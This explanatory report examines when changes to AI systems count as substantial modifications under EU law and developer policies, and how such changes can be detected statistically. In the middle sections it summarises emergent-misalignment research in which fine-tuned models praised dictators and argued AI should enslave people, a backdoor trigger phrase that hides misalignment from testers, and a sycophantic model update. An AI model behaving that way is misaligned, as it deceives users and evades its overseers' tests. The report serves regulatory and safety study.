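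The Act's definition builds on older EU product law, which the Commission explains in a 2022 notice called the Blue Guide. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if it meets three criteria:

- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

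The AI Act's definition has no equivalent of the second criterion. On a literal reading, an update that halved the hiring tool's error rate would "affect" its compliance with the accuracy requirement and could count as substantial. Under the Blue Guide, the same update would count only if it also created a new hazard or raised the risk.

Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer also need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, which reduces the work of a new assessment. If the retailer adds video analysis to its tool, some of the tests on CVs may still be valid. Unaffected aspects are much harder to identify when the retailer switches to a new language model, because the model contributes to everything the tool does.

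### Five changes to a hiring tool

The retailer's vendor assessed its tool for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE examines one large change to that tool and four variants. Several answers depend on facts about the original assessment.

| Change | Who makes it | Substantial modification? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing staff for promotion, with attendance and performance data and video analysis | Retailer | Probably | The tool gains a different high-risk use, plus data and functions that nobody validated |
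| Using the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Unclear | Whether widening a purpose within one listed use is enough |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Probably not, if planned | Whether the results stay within the limits in the original assessment |
| Adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Unclear | Whether the vendor assessed the full range of settings |
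| Replacing the underlying language model | Vendor | Depends on the plan | Whether the vendor anticipated such a replacement and its effect on accuracy |

The extension to every job is hard to classify because the Act lists recruitment as a single use, whatever the job. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial, but asks for guidance on expansion within a single use. The Act refers to the purpose for which the system "has been assessed", and this vendor assessed its tool against a profile for shop jobs, which gives some support for treating the extension as substantial. Doing so also makes sense for applicants, since nobody knows how well the tool ranks accountants.

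Settings can matter more than they seem to. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The model stays the same, and only the cut-off moves:

| Share of men shortlisted | Share of women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.87 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.69 |

Lowering the cut-off, as the HR department does in CERRE's example, would improve the ratio here. Raising it in a year with few vacancies would push the ratio well below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. The vendor expected customers to change the cut-off, since it built a screen for doing so, but it may have tested only the default. It could avoid the problem by assessing the tool across a range of cut-offs and blocking any setting outside it.

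If a new cut-off did count as a substantial modification, an HR manager who changed it could make the retailer a provider without realising it. The vendor might not know either. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. Once there is a new provider, the original one must give it information and reasonable technical access, but how much of each is not yet settled.

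### A permitted update in a hospital

The hospital in CERRE's other main case has four AI tools from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk, and the second is a ward alarm that uses the score. The third advises on anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with high-risk patients, and the fourth uses the alarm's output to help allocate beds.

The first vendor, which supplies the risk scores, recalibrates them under a change plan declared in advance. Suppose its tool used to mark 20 of every 100 patients as high-risk and now marks 14, because it had overestimated the risk for some older people. The other six move from the tighter alarm limits to looser ones, which the ward tool's vendor chose for patients with low scores under the old version and never tested on patients like these. Any alarm errors then affect decisions about beds.

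None of this is likely to be a substantial modification, because the first vendor planned its change and nobody changed the other three tools. The hospital's combined arrangement could become less safe without any vendor having to reassess anything.

A definition that covers one product at a time will keep missing cases like this. The hospital could treat a shift in one tool's outputs as a change to every tool that receives them. The ward tool's vendor would state the mix of scores on which it tested the alarm, and the hospital would retest the alarm if the mix moved outside what the vendor had tested. The first vendor's change plan could include a forecast of how the scores would move. Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible, but the hospital is the obvious candidate for the retest because it connected the tools and may be the only party that knows all the links.

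### Guidance that is still to come

The Commission's list of planned guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes one on substantial modification. The Commission intended to issue it in 2026, but it was still forthcoming when CERRE published its paper in June, so companies have the definition, the recital and the Blue Guide to work from.

Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should give criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance. These would cover new functions that create or increase risks, significant changes in how well the system does its job, and significant changes in qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. He also gives examples for his four layers of change:

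| Layer | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback, making the model unlearn something |
| System | New tools or data sources, software that lets the model act as an agent, prompts that unlock new abilities |
| Safeguards | Different input or output filters, new safety thresholds |
| Organisation | Different human oversight, a new team in charge of monitoring, a transfer of control between provider and deployer |

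The layers are useful mainly as a checklist. Engineers tend to record new models and software releases, but a company may have no record of when a recruiter stopped checking most of the system's rejections. A change's layer is a poor guide to its importance. Replacing a filter could matter more than retraining the whole model, so a reviewer still has to look at the effects of each change.

The guidelines could also list changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical device software already does with worked examples and a flowchart. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, offers another method. Companies consider whether an update opens new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. This works fairly well for connecting an AI system to a new tool, but it is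 less helpful for a change in how a hiring tool treats older applicants, because there is no attacker.

Schnurr wants routine changes to be exempt, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. He acknowledges that exempt updates can add up. His series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from the exemption, though they aren't responsible for his conclusions.

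Schnurr proposes a periodic backstop like R-BED's, in which someone checks whether the small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The Act already supplies a fixed baseline, because it defines a substantial modification relative to the initial conformity assessment, not the previous version. But it sets no date on which anyone must make the comparison. Schnurr doesn't propose an interval, and he notes that the check would add to companies' costs. For the hiring tool, the cost could be small if the vendor kept its original test set and reran it each year.

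### Rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare a change with, so the European Commission measures the change by the computing power it uses. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

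The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidance, and the rule has the advantage that a company can work out before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold, without hiring a lawyer or testing anything.

Staying below the one-third threshold does not determine a system's status under the high-risk rules. If the retailer's HR department fine-tunes the model inside its hiring tool, it will almost certainly stay below the threshold but may still make a substantial modification to the tool. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. CERRE gives the example of a firm that uses a carefully written prompt to turn a general-purpose system into a CV-ranking tool, which changes the system's purpose to recruitment but leaves the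 model unchanged.

CERRE's harder cases involve no decision to build anything. HR staff may begin to compare candidates with a general-purpose assistant, and university teachers may use one to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work by hand. If either use counted as high-risk, many ordinary customers would become providers. An agent might even begin such work on its own while pursuing a broader task, with no human decision to serve as the trigger.

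Developers of the most capable models face broader triggers under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which offers a voluntary way to comply and has been signed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Measure 1.2 commits signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that each company chooses. These points may depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computing power used for each answer, or the tools the model can use. A full risk assessment is due before release and again when the conditions in Measure 7.6 are met.

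Measure 7.6 applies when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Examples include changes in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. They also include changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and discoveries that cast doubt on the original tests. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

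This definition comes closest of those in force to the idea of a material change, because it refers directly to whether the earlier conclusion still holds. It even covers a model that hasn't changed, if researchers have found better ways to test it. But it sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether the term applies.

California's SB 53 relies on developers even more openly. The law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Kwon and Casper found the same reliance on companies' judgement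 in the rules on internal use. Because the frameworks are published, outsiders can at least compare companies' thresholds and complain when a company ignores its own.

### What AI developers use

The leading developers began with measures of size and later moved towards judgements about capability. Early versions of their policies used "effective compute", which adjusts the computing power spent on training for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and an algorithm twice as efficient would have four times the effective compute.

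| Policy | Early triggers for new tests | Later triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | February 2026: risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 2024: every sixfold increase, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | September 2025: a new model's first external release, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
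| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2023: every increase of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: new frontier models, major new agents, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |

OpenAI's 2025 version also covers changes in how the company offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. This is a good trigger because such a change could greatly alter the danger without altering the model's abilities.

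Under the early multiples, OpenAI would have tested again after a little more than a twofold increase in compute, and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. None of the companies showed that risks changed at its chosen number. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added a time limit, which suggests they knew that compute would not reflect improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic extended its limit from three months to six in the October 2024 version of its policy.

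A trigger based on capability can miss changes in what a model tends to do. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users didn't make the model notably more capable, so a rule about large gains in capability gave OpenAI no reason to stop the update. The EU's Code of Practice explicitly covers such tendencies, which makes it a better guide for ordinary updates.

### Why the amount of training is a poor guide

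The one-third rule is easy to test with numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. If a company then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which is about the length of 75 novels, it uses:

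6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

The fine-tuning uses 1/500,000 of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens differs. The company would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and hardly any business has that much text. Prompt edits, new tools and new settings involve no training, so they count as zero compute.

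Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how much a small amount of training can change a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Even at 1,000 tokens an example, that is only 6 million tokens. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

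On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers praised violent dictators, and others argued that AI should enslave people. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. An open-weight model trained on the same examples gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 5% of the time.

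The comparison groups are the best evidence against size as a proxy. One copy of the model had the same amount of training on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, though their training used about as much computing power as that of the copy that did. In the class example, even the assistant's code was the same as in that copy's training. The apparent intent behind the code was different, and counting operations can't detect that.

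Size still had some influence. When the researchers repeated only 500 different examples to keep the number of training steps equal, the effect was much weaker. The computing power stayed the same, so the variety of the data mattered.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and similar text, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They could produce the effect by training only a tiny number of added parameters. A rule based on the share of weights changed would therefore fail in the same way as one based on computing power.

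These experiments show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The researchers trained models on harmful material and looked for harmful results. A retailer fine-tuning a model on old job applications would do neither, but its data might still contain something comparable, such as years of decisions by a manager who quietly rejected older applicants.

Training meant to have broad effects often has only narrow ones. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He describes one company's experience and gives no rate, but Anthropic has trained more models than most developers.

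Lindsey's remark is compatible with the experiments. A narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour widely, while an ambitious training effort can change it in only a few settings. ChatGPT's goblin habit came from one optional personality and then spread beyond it. A threshold based on the size of a change would therefore exempt some small changes that need a full review and require full reviews of some large ones that made little difference.

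The Commission's rule was designed to decide who must document a general-purpose model, and a high compute threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare thousands of small firms the work of documentation. Compute is also a reasonable guide when a developer trains a much larger model from scratch, because such models usually gain new abilities. But a modification that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute may still need a safety review.

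### Choosing between the tests

| Basis of the test | Can a company predict the answer? | How it could avoid a review | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes, by calculation | Change the prompt or tools instead of training | Small changes with large effects |
| Listed events | Usually, if the list is specific | Make a change that the list doesn't mention, or describe it as something else | New kinds of change, and gradual ones that nobody announces |
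| Behaviour | Only after testing | Choose easy tests or wide margins | Anything the tests don't measure |
| Purpose | In clear cases | Declare a very broad purpose at the start | A worse system doing the same job |

The Act gives providers some control over the result of a purpose test, because it defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A vendor could use a broad description such as "decision support for human resources" and later claim that it always included promotions. A regulator can limit this by requiring test results for every use the description covers.

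Listing the specific events that trigger a review leaves less room for argument. If a contract names any replacement of the language model as a trigger, the parties only have to establish whether the vendor replaced it. However, lists go out of date, and a long one brings back the problem of reviewing every update in full.

A behavioural test measures what people want to know, which is whether the system behaves differently after the change. It is the only one of the four tests that could have distinguished Betley's insecure-code model from the two comparison models. It also lets harmless changes through quickly, even if they look major in the release notes. But the company gets the result only after making and testing the change, so the test is of little use for planning.

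Behavioural tests can also fail completely. In another of Betley's experiments, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase, but the rate rose sharply with it. A reviewer who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model, though one who knew it had been retrained on data from an unknown source would have had a reason to look harder.

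The tests therefore work best in combination. For the hiring tool, a new purpose, a new language model, a new source of personal data or a new power to act should lead to a re-review regardless of test results. Every other change, including an edit to the prompt, should go through a short set of automated tests, with a re-review if the results differ from the approved baseline by more than an agreed margin. Size adds little here, because a new language model already leads to a re-review and the retailer will never train its own.

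Better evidence could show where to draw these lines. A large developer could take 1,000 past changes, apply each test to them, and have reviewers who don't know the results examine every change in full. Suppose the reviewers found that 40 of the changes had been material. A list of events might have flagged 100 changes, including 30 of the 40. A behavioural test might have flagged 300, including 38. The behavioural test would require 200 more reviews and miss eight fewer material changes:

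200 ÷ 8 = 25 extra reviews for each additional material change caught

If a full review takes one person two weeks, 25 reviews take 50 weeks. That much work would be excessive for a tool that suggests product descriptions but probably worthwhile for the hospital's ward alarm. The choice of test therefore depends partly on how much harm a missed change can do, and a single definition of a material change for every high-risk system will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

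Reviewing 1,000 changes in full would take one person about 40 years. The developer could instead review a random sample of 300 changes that a test had cleared. If none were material, then by the rule of three, the developer could be about 95% confident that the test had missed material changes in fewer than 1% of the cases it cleared. The developer would need to have kept the old versions, prompts and settings, and to let someone outside the company choose the sample.

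## How a material change is detected

A definition of a material change is useful only if somebody notices when one happens. The retailer can require a re-review whenever its vendor replaces the language model in the hiring tool, but the rule has no effect if the vendor doesn't disclose the replacement and the rankings still look plausible. Tracking declared changes mostly requires good records, while finding undeclared ones requires statistics and often more data than an organisation has.

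### Changes that somebody declares

An inventory lists every component that can alter the system's behaviour. For the hiring tool, these include the language model, the prompt, the scoring weights, the shortlist cut-off, the filters and the connected data sources. The inventory records each component's version, owner and date of last change. A program can compare the live settings with the inventory every night and alert the owner to any difference. The retailer can do this only for components it can read, so the vendor has to keep an inventory of the rest.

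Cryptographic hashes make the comparison quick. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one character produces a completely different string. If the retailer stores the hash of the approved prompt, it can check whether the current prompt is identical. But the hash doesn't show how much a change matters. Correcting a typo and deleting an instruction to ignore applicants' ages would both produce an unrelated string. A matching hash doesn't rule out a change in behaviour either, because the applicants or the servers may have changed.

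Customers who reach a model over the internet can't hash its weights, so they rely on the provider's version names. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind each model ID will never change and that any updated model will get a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the servers' request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, and Anthropic acknowledges that updating these occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Staying on one model ID would not have protected customers from the server faults of 2025.

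Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 24 November 2026 the company updated "chat-latest", which points to the latest model in ChatGPT and which OpenAI plans to keep updating. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for finished products. A vendor that built a hiring tool on "chat-latest" would accept new models without reviewing them.

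Providers give better notice of a model's retirement than of changes in its behaviour. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine companies that offer their own models publicly document changes to models that stay in service. Eight publish release notes, but fewer than half describe changes in the behaviour of an existing version, and only two flag changes that affect safety.

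None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model they are using is the one in its published safety tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't match one set of names to the other. One researcher did all the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Large customers may get better information under private contracts.

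Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, so a customer can record which version it tested. The customer still has to trust that Replicate is running the version on the label. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. In a trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by less than 3% and delayed the first word of each answer by 16%. Customers would still have to trust the chip maker, and providers would have to agree to use the technology.

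### Testing a model through its interface

Without such proof, a customer can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. A language model's answers vary even when the model has not changed, so the customer collects several answers to each prompt and uses a two-sample test to estimate whether the earlier and later answers differ by more than chance would explain. The retailer could apply this test to the scores its tool gives to 500 test applications. A vendor that rents a language model has to compare passages of text, which is harder.

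Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the approach that much later work builds on. They collected ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model and the same number from the service under test. A customer without a trusted copy can use the service's own earlier answers. The test lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions at which their characters match, and combines three averages:

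distance = similarity among old answers + similarity among new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two old answers match at an average of 30 positions in every 100, two new answers at 34, and an old and a new answer at 28. The distance is 30 + 34 − (2 × 28) = 8. To find out whether chance could explain this, the customer shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If only ten shuffles produce a distance of 8 or more, chance alone would produce a distance that large about 1% of the time.

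In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that ran Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

The test is weaker against a provider that cheats only some of the time. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that used a quantised model, one with its weights stored at lower precision to save money, for 20% of its answers. The test did no better than chance at detecting this. Honest providers can also fail the test, because their software runs the same model slightly differently. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much, since a one-line system prompt usually made models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identify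 themselves as Meta's Llama.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve both problems. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be coming from that model. An honest provider's choices, such as a different randomness setting, tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a provider used another model for one answer in ten, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

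Neither an adapted version of Gao's test nor a rival test caught any of these substitutions in the main comparison on short answers. According to *DiFR* (2025), the rival test compares each answer with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The *API-TAIL* method also failed in one setting, where the substitute was the advertised model's predecessor, running on its developer's platform. When the predecessor supplied one answer in ten, the method never caught it, even with 400 requests.

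Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the words alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each service the letter "x" every hour, asked for a single token in reply, and compared the average probabilities from one day with those from the next. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They tracked 189 services over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details.

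Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar accuracy with text alone. They looked for short prompts on which a model was almost evenly split between two opening words. A tiny change in the weights makes such a prompt start to produce only one of the words. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, they found lasting changes in eight. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

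The tests differ greatly in cost and in what they need. The yearly figures are for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | What it needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text, plus a trusted copy or earlier answers | Under $1 per audit | A substitute used for a small share of answers |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, plus the advertised model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor | A closely related older model |
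| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year | Changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | The first word of each answer | $2.20 a year | The same, and any change at the 22% of services with no suitable prompt |

Repeating a 100-question algebra test every hour would cost $332 a year, and Chauvin and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than tracking probabilities. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a model unmonitored. But these cheap tests can't identify what changed, and a provider could learn to recognise the letter "x" and handle it differently. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies have contract terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it.

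One test suited to agents compares which tools a model chooses in set situations. *AgentProv* (2026) used this test and detected the change of model in all 630 pairs of model versions it tried. Small edits to a prompt rarely affect these choices, which helps a tester recognise a new model even when the prompt has also been edited. It also means the test could easily miss a harmful prompt edit.

Resellers may deserve the closest checks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models and found widespread model substitution. One service that advertised GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

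### Changes in the inputs

Even if the vendor never alters the hiring tool, the applicants may change. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges of monitoring. The usual method is to record the distribution of an input feature at launch and measure how far it has moved since.

Suppose that at launch 50% of CVs were short, 30% were medium and 20% were long. A year later, after many applicants have started using chatbots, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), adds up a term for each category:

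PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

PSI = (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) + 0 + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.24

A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift, so this shift is close to major. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is another measure, equal to the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The share of short CVs has fallen from 50% to 30%, and the share of short or medium CVs from 80% to 60%, so the largest gap is 20 percentage points. The same statistic works on outputs. *You've Changed* (2025) applied it to linguistic features of models' text and could distinguish between models and detect subtle prompt injection attacks.

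A shift in the inputs may do no harm, because the tool may rank long CVs just as well as short ones. It is more dangerous if a different kind of applicant becomes the best choice while the CVs look the same, because no measure of the inputs would show the change. This could happen if the retailer installs self-service tills and its shops then need people who are good at helping customers rather than fast cashiers.

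### Control charts for slow changes

Factories have used control charts for about a century to separate real changes from weekly noise. Suppose that about 400 women apply to the retailer each week and the tool normally shortlists 24% of them. By chance alone, the weekly figure has a standard deviation of:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

A standard chart raises an alarm when a week's figure is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below about 17.6% or above 30.4%. This catches a sudden collapse. But if the true rate slips to 22%, the chart will take more than a year on average to raise an alarm, because a single week's figure will rarely fall below 17.6%. During that time, if the tool still shortlists 30% of men, the impact ratio for women will be 0.73, down from 0.8.

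A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting shifts faster because it remembers earlier weeks. The retailer picks the midpoint between the normal rate and the rate it wants to catch, here 23%, and updates a running total each week:

new total = old total + 23 − this week's percentage, or zero if the result is negative

While the true rate is 24%, the total tends to fall back to zero. If the rate drops to 22%, the total grows by about one point a week, so an alarm set at 11 points will sound after about 11 weeks on average. Either chart would give a false alarm of a fall less than once in ten years. The retailer would have to choose the midpoint in advance, and a CUSUM set up to detect a fall won't detect a rise.

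### How many labelled cases it takes

Shortlist rates are available immediately, but they don't show whether the tool is making more mistakes. For that, the retailer needs labelled cases, meaning cases for which somebody has established the right answer. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the rate it wants to catch, the number of cases it needs is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

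The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The figure 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test catches a real rise to p₁ 80% of the time. For a rise from 2% to 3%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.171) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Time at 500 labelled cases a month |
|---|---|---|
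| From 2% to 3% | About 1,400 | About three months |
| From 0.1% to 0.15% | About 28,600 | Nearly five years |

Errors increase by half in both examples, but the increase in the rarer error takes 20 times as many cases to detect. Large changes take far fewer cases to detect, and a jump from 2% to 6% takes fewer than 200, which the retailer would collect in under two weeks.

These figures apply only if the retailer already knows its normal error rate precisely. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size as the new one, it needs about 3,000 cases from each period to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. It also needs enough cases from each group it checks separately. If one labelled case in ten concerns an applicant over 50, the retailer gets 50 such cases a month and needs 28 months to detect the same rise among older applicants, even if it already knows their normal error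 rate.

A team that can't wait may be tempted to check the results every week and stop as soon as they look significant. This produces too many false alarms. If a team checks accumulating data ten times at evenly spaced points, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate will raise one about 19% of the time. A sequential test allows for repeated checks. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every case:

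- After an error, it multiplies the score by 0.03 ÷ 0.02, or 1.5.
- After a correct answer, it multiplies the score by 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99.

If the score reaches 16, the team concludes that the error rate has risen to 3%. If it falls to 0.21, they conclude that the rate is still 2% and start again. These limits give about the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before. If the rate is 3%, the test needs about 860 cases on average instead of 1,400, which saves the retailer about a month. An unlucky run can take longer.

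### When the right answer comes late or never

All these calculations start from the day the right answers become available. If the retailer needs six months to judge whether a new employee was a good choice, a rise in bad hires that should take three months to detect will take nine. A rise in wrong rejections could go unnoticed, because the retailer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should estimate the risk that a system is breaking a requirement and state how uncertain they are, because the right answers may be delayed or unavailable.

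The retailer can get some of the missing answers by having recruiters do blind checks of 50 random applications a week, which would provide 1,400 labels in 28 weeks. These labels measure the tool's agreement with recruiters, who also make mistakes. The retailer could also interview a small random share of the applicants the tool would have rejected and hire the good ones. This is more expensive, but their later performance is the only direct evidence of how many good applicants the tool rejects.

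Faster signals, such as the missing data in Kopanitsa's hospital systems, can fill some of the gap. For the hiring tool, one might be how often recruiters overrule a ranking, provided that the retailer also tests whether recruiters are still checking the rankings.

### False alarms

Monitoring more measures produces more false alarms. If the retailer tests 20 measures every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the expected number is:

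20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day

At the 0.1% level, it is:

20 × 0.001 × 365 ≈ 7 false alarms a year

The retailer could investigate seven alarms a year, but staff who got one every day would soon ignore them. Even at the stricter level, if the tool has one material change a year and the monitoring catches it, only one alarm in eight will be real.

A stricter significance level also makes real changes harder to detect. At the 0.1% level, detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3% takes about 3,300 labelled cases, or between six and seven months at 500 a month. It therefore makes sense to use strict levels for measures with plenty of data, such as shortlist rates, and to test the error rate less often at a more lenient level.

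Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for confirmation. A 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the results stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more. This rule filters out brief disturbances, but it would also have filtered out the 16 hours in which Grok praised Hitler. A measure of severe harm should therefore alert someone at the first reading that crosses the threshold, even if many of the alerts are false.

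### Turning a threshold into a trigger

A statistically significant change is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it may be too small to matter. With a million labelled cases, a rise in errors from 2% to 2.05% would be highly significant, though few people would repeat a review because of it. In a small sample, a change that does matter may not be significant. A tool with a 2% error rate makes four or more errors in 100 cases about one time in seven, so four errors would not be significant even if the true rate had doubled.

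The tests of text have the same limitation. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. An alarm from such a test is a good reason to repeat the launch tests, but it isn't enough to reject the new version.

To set a useful trigger, the retailer first decides how large a change would matter. Suppose its normal error rate is 2% and it would not have approved the tool at 3%. After 1,400 labelled cases it finds 50 errors, a rate of 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.7% to 4.7%. The rate has almost certainly risen, but the true figure could still be just below 3%. A written rule could cover each possible result:

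| Where the confidence interval lies | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 3% | Carries on |
| On both sides of 3% | Labels more cases, and starts a re-review if the answer is still unclear after two months |
| Entirely above 3% | Starts a re-review within five working days and sends every rejection to a recruiter until it ends |

The rule should also name the person who must act. The two-month limit prevents a shortage of data from postponing the re-review indefinitely.

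Even a simple threshold has to suit the sample size. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends running a benchmark in at least three sessions and flagging a service if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%. If each of three sessions used 100 fresh questions and the model answered 80% correctly, the standard deviation would exceed 5% by chance about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 questions per session, this would almost never happen.

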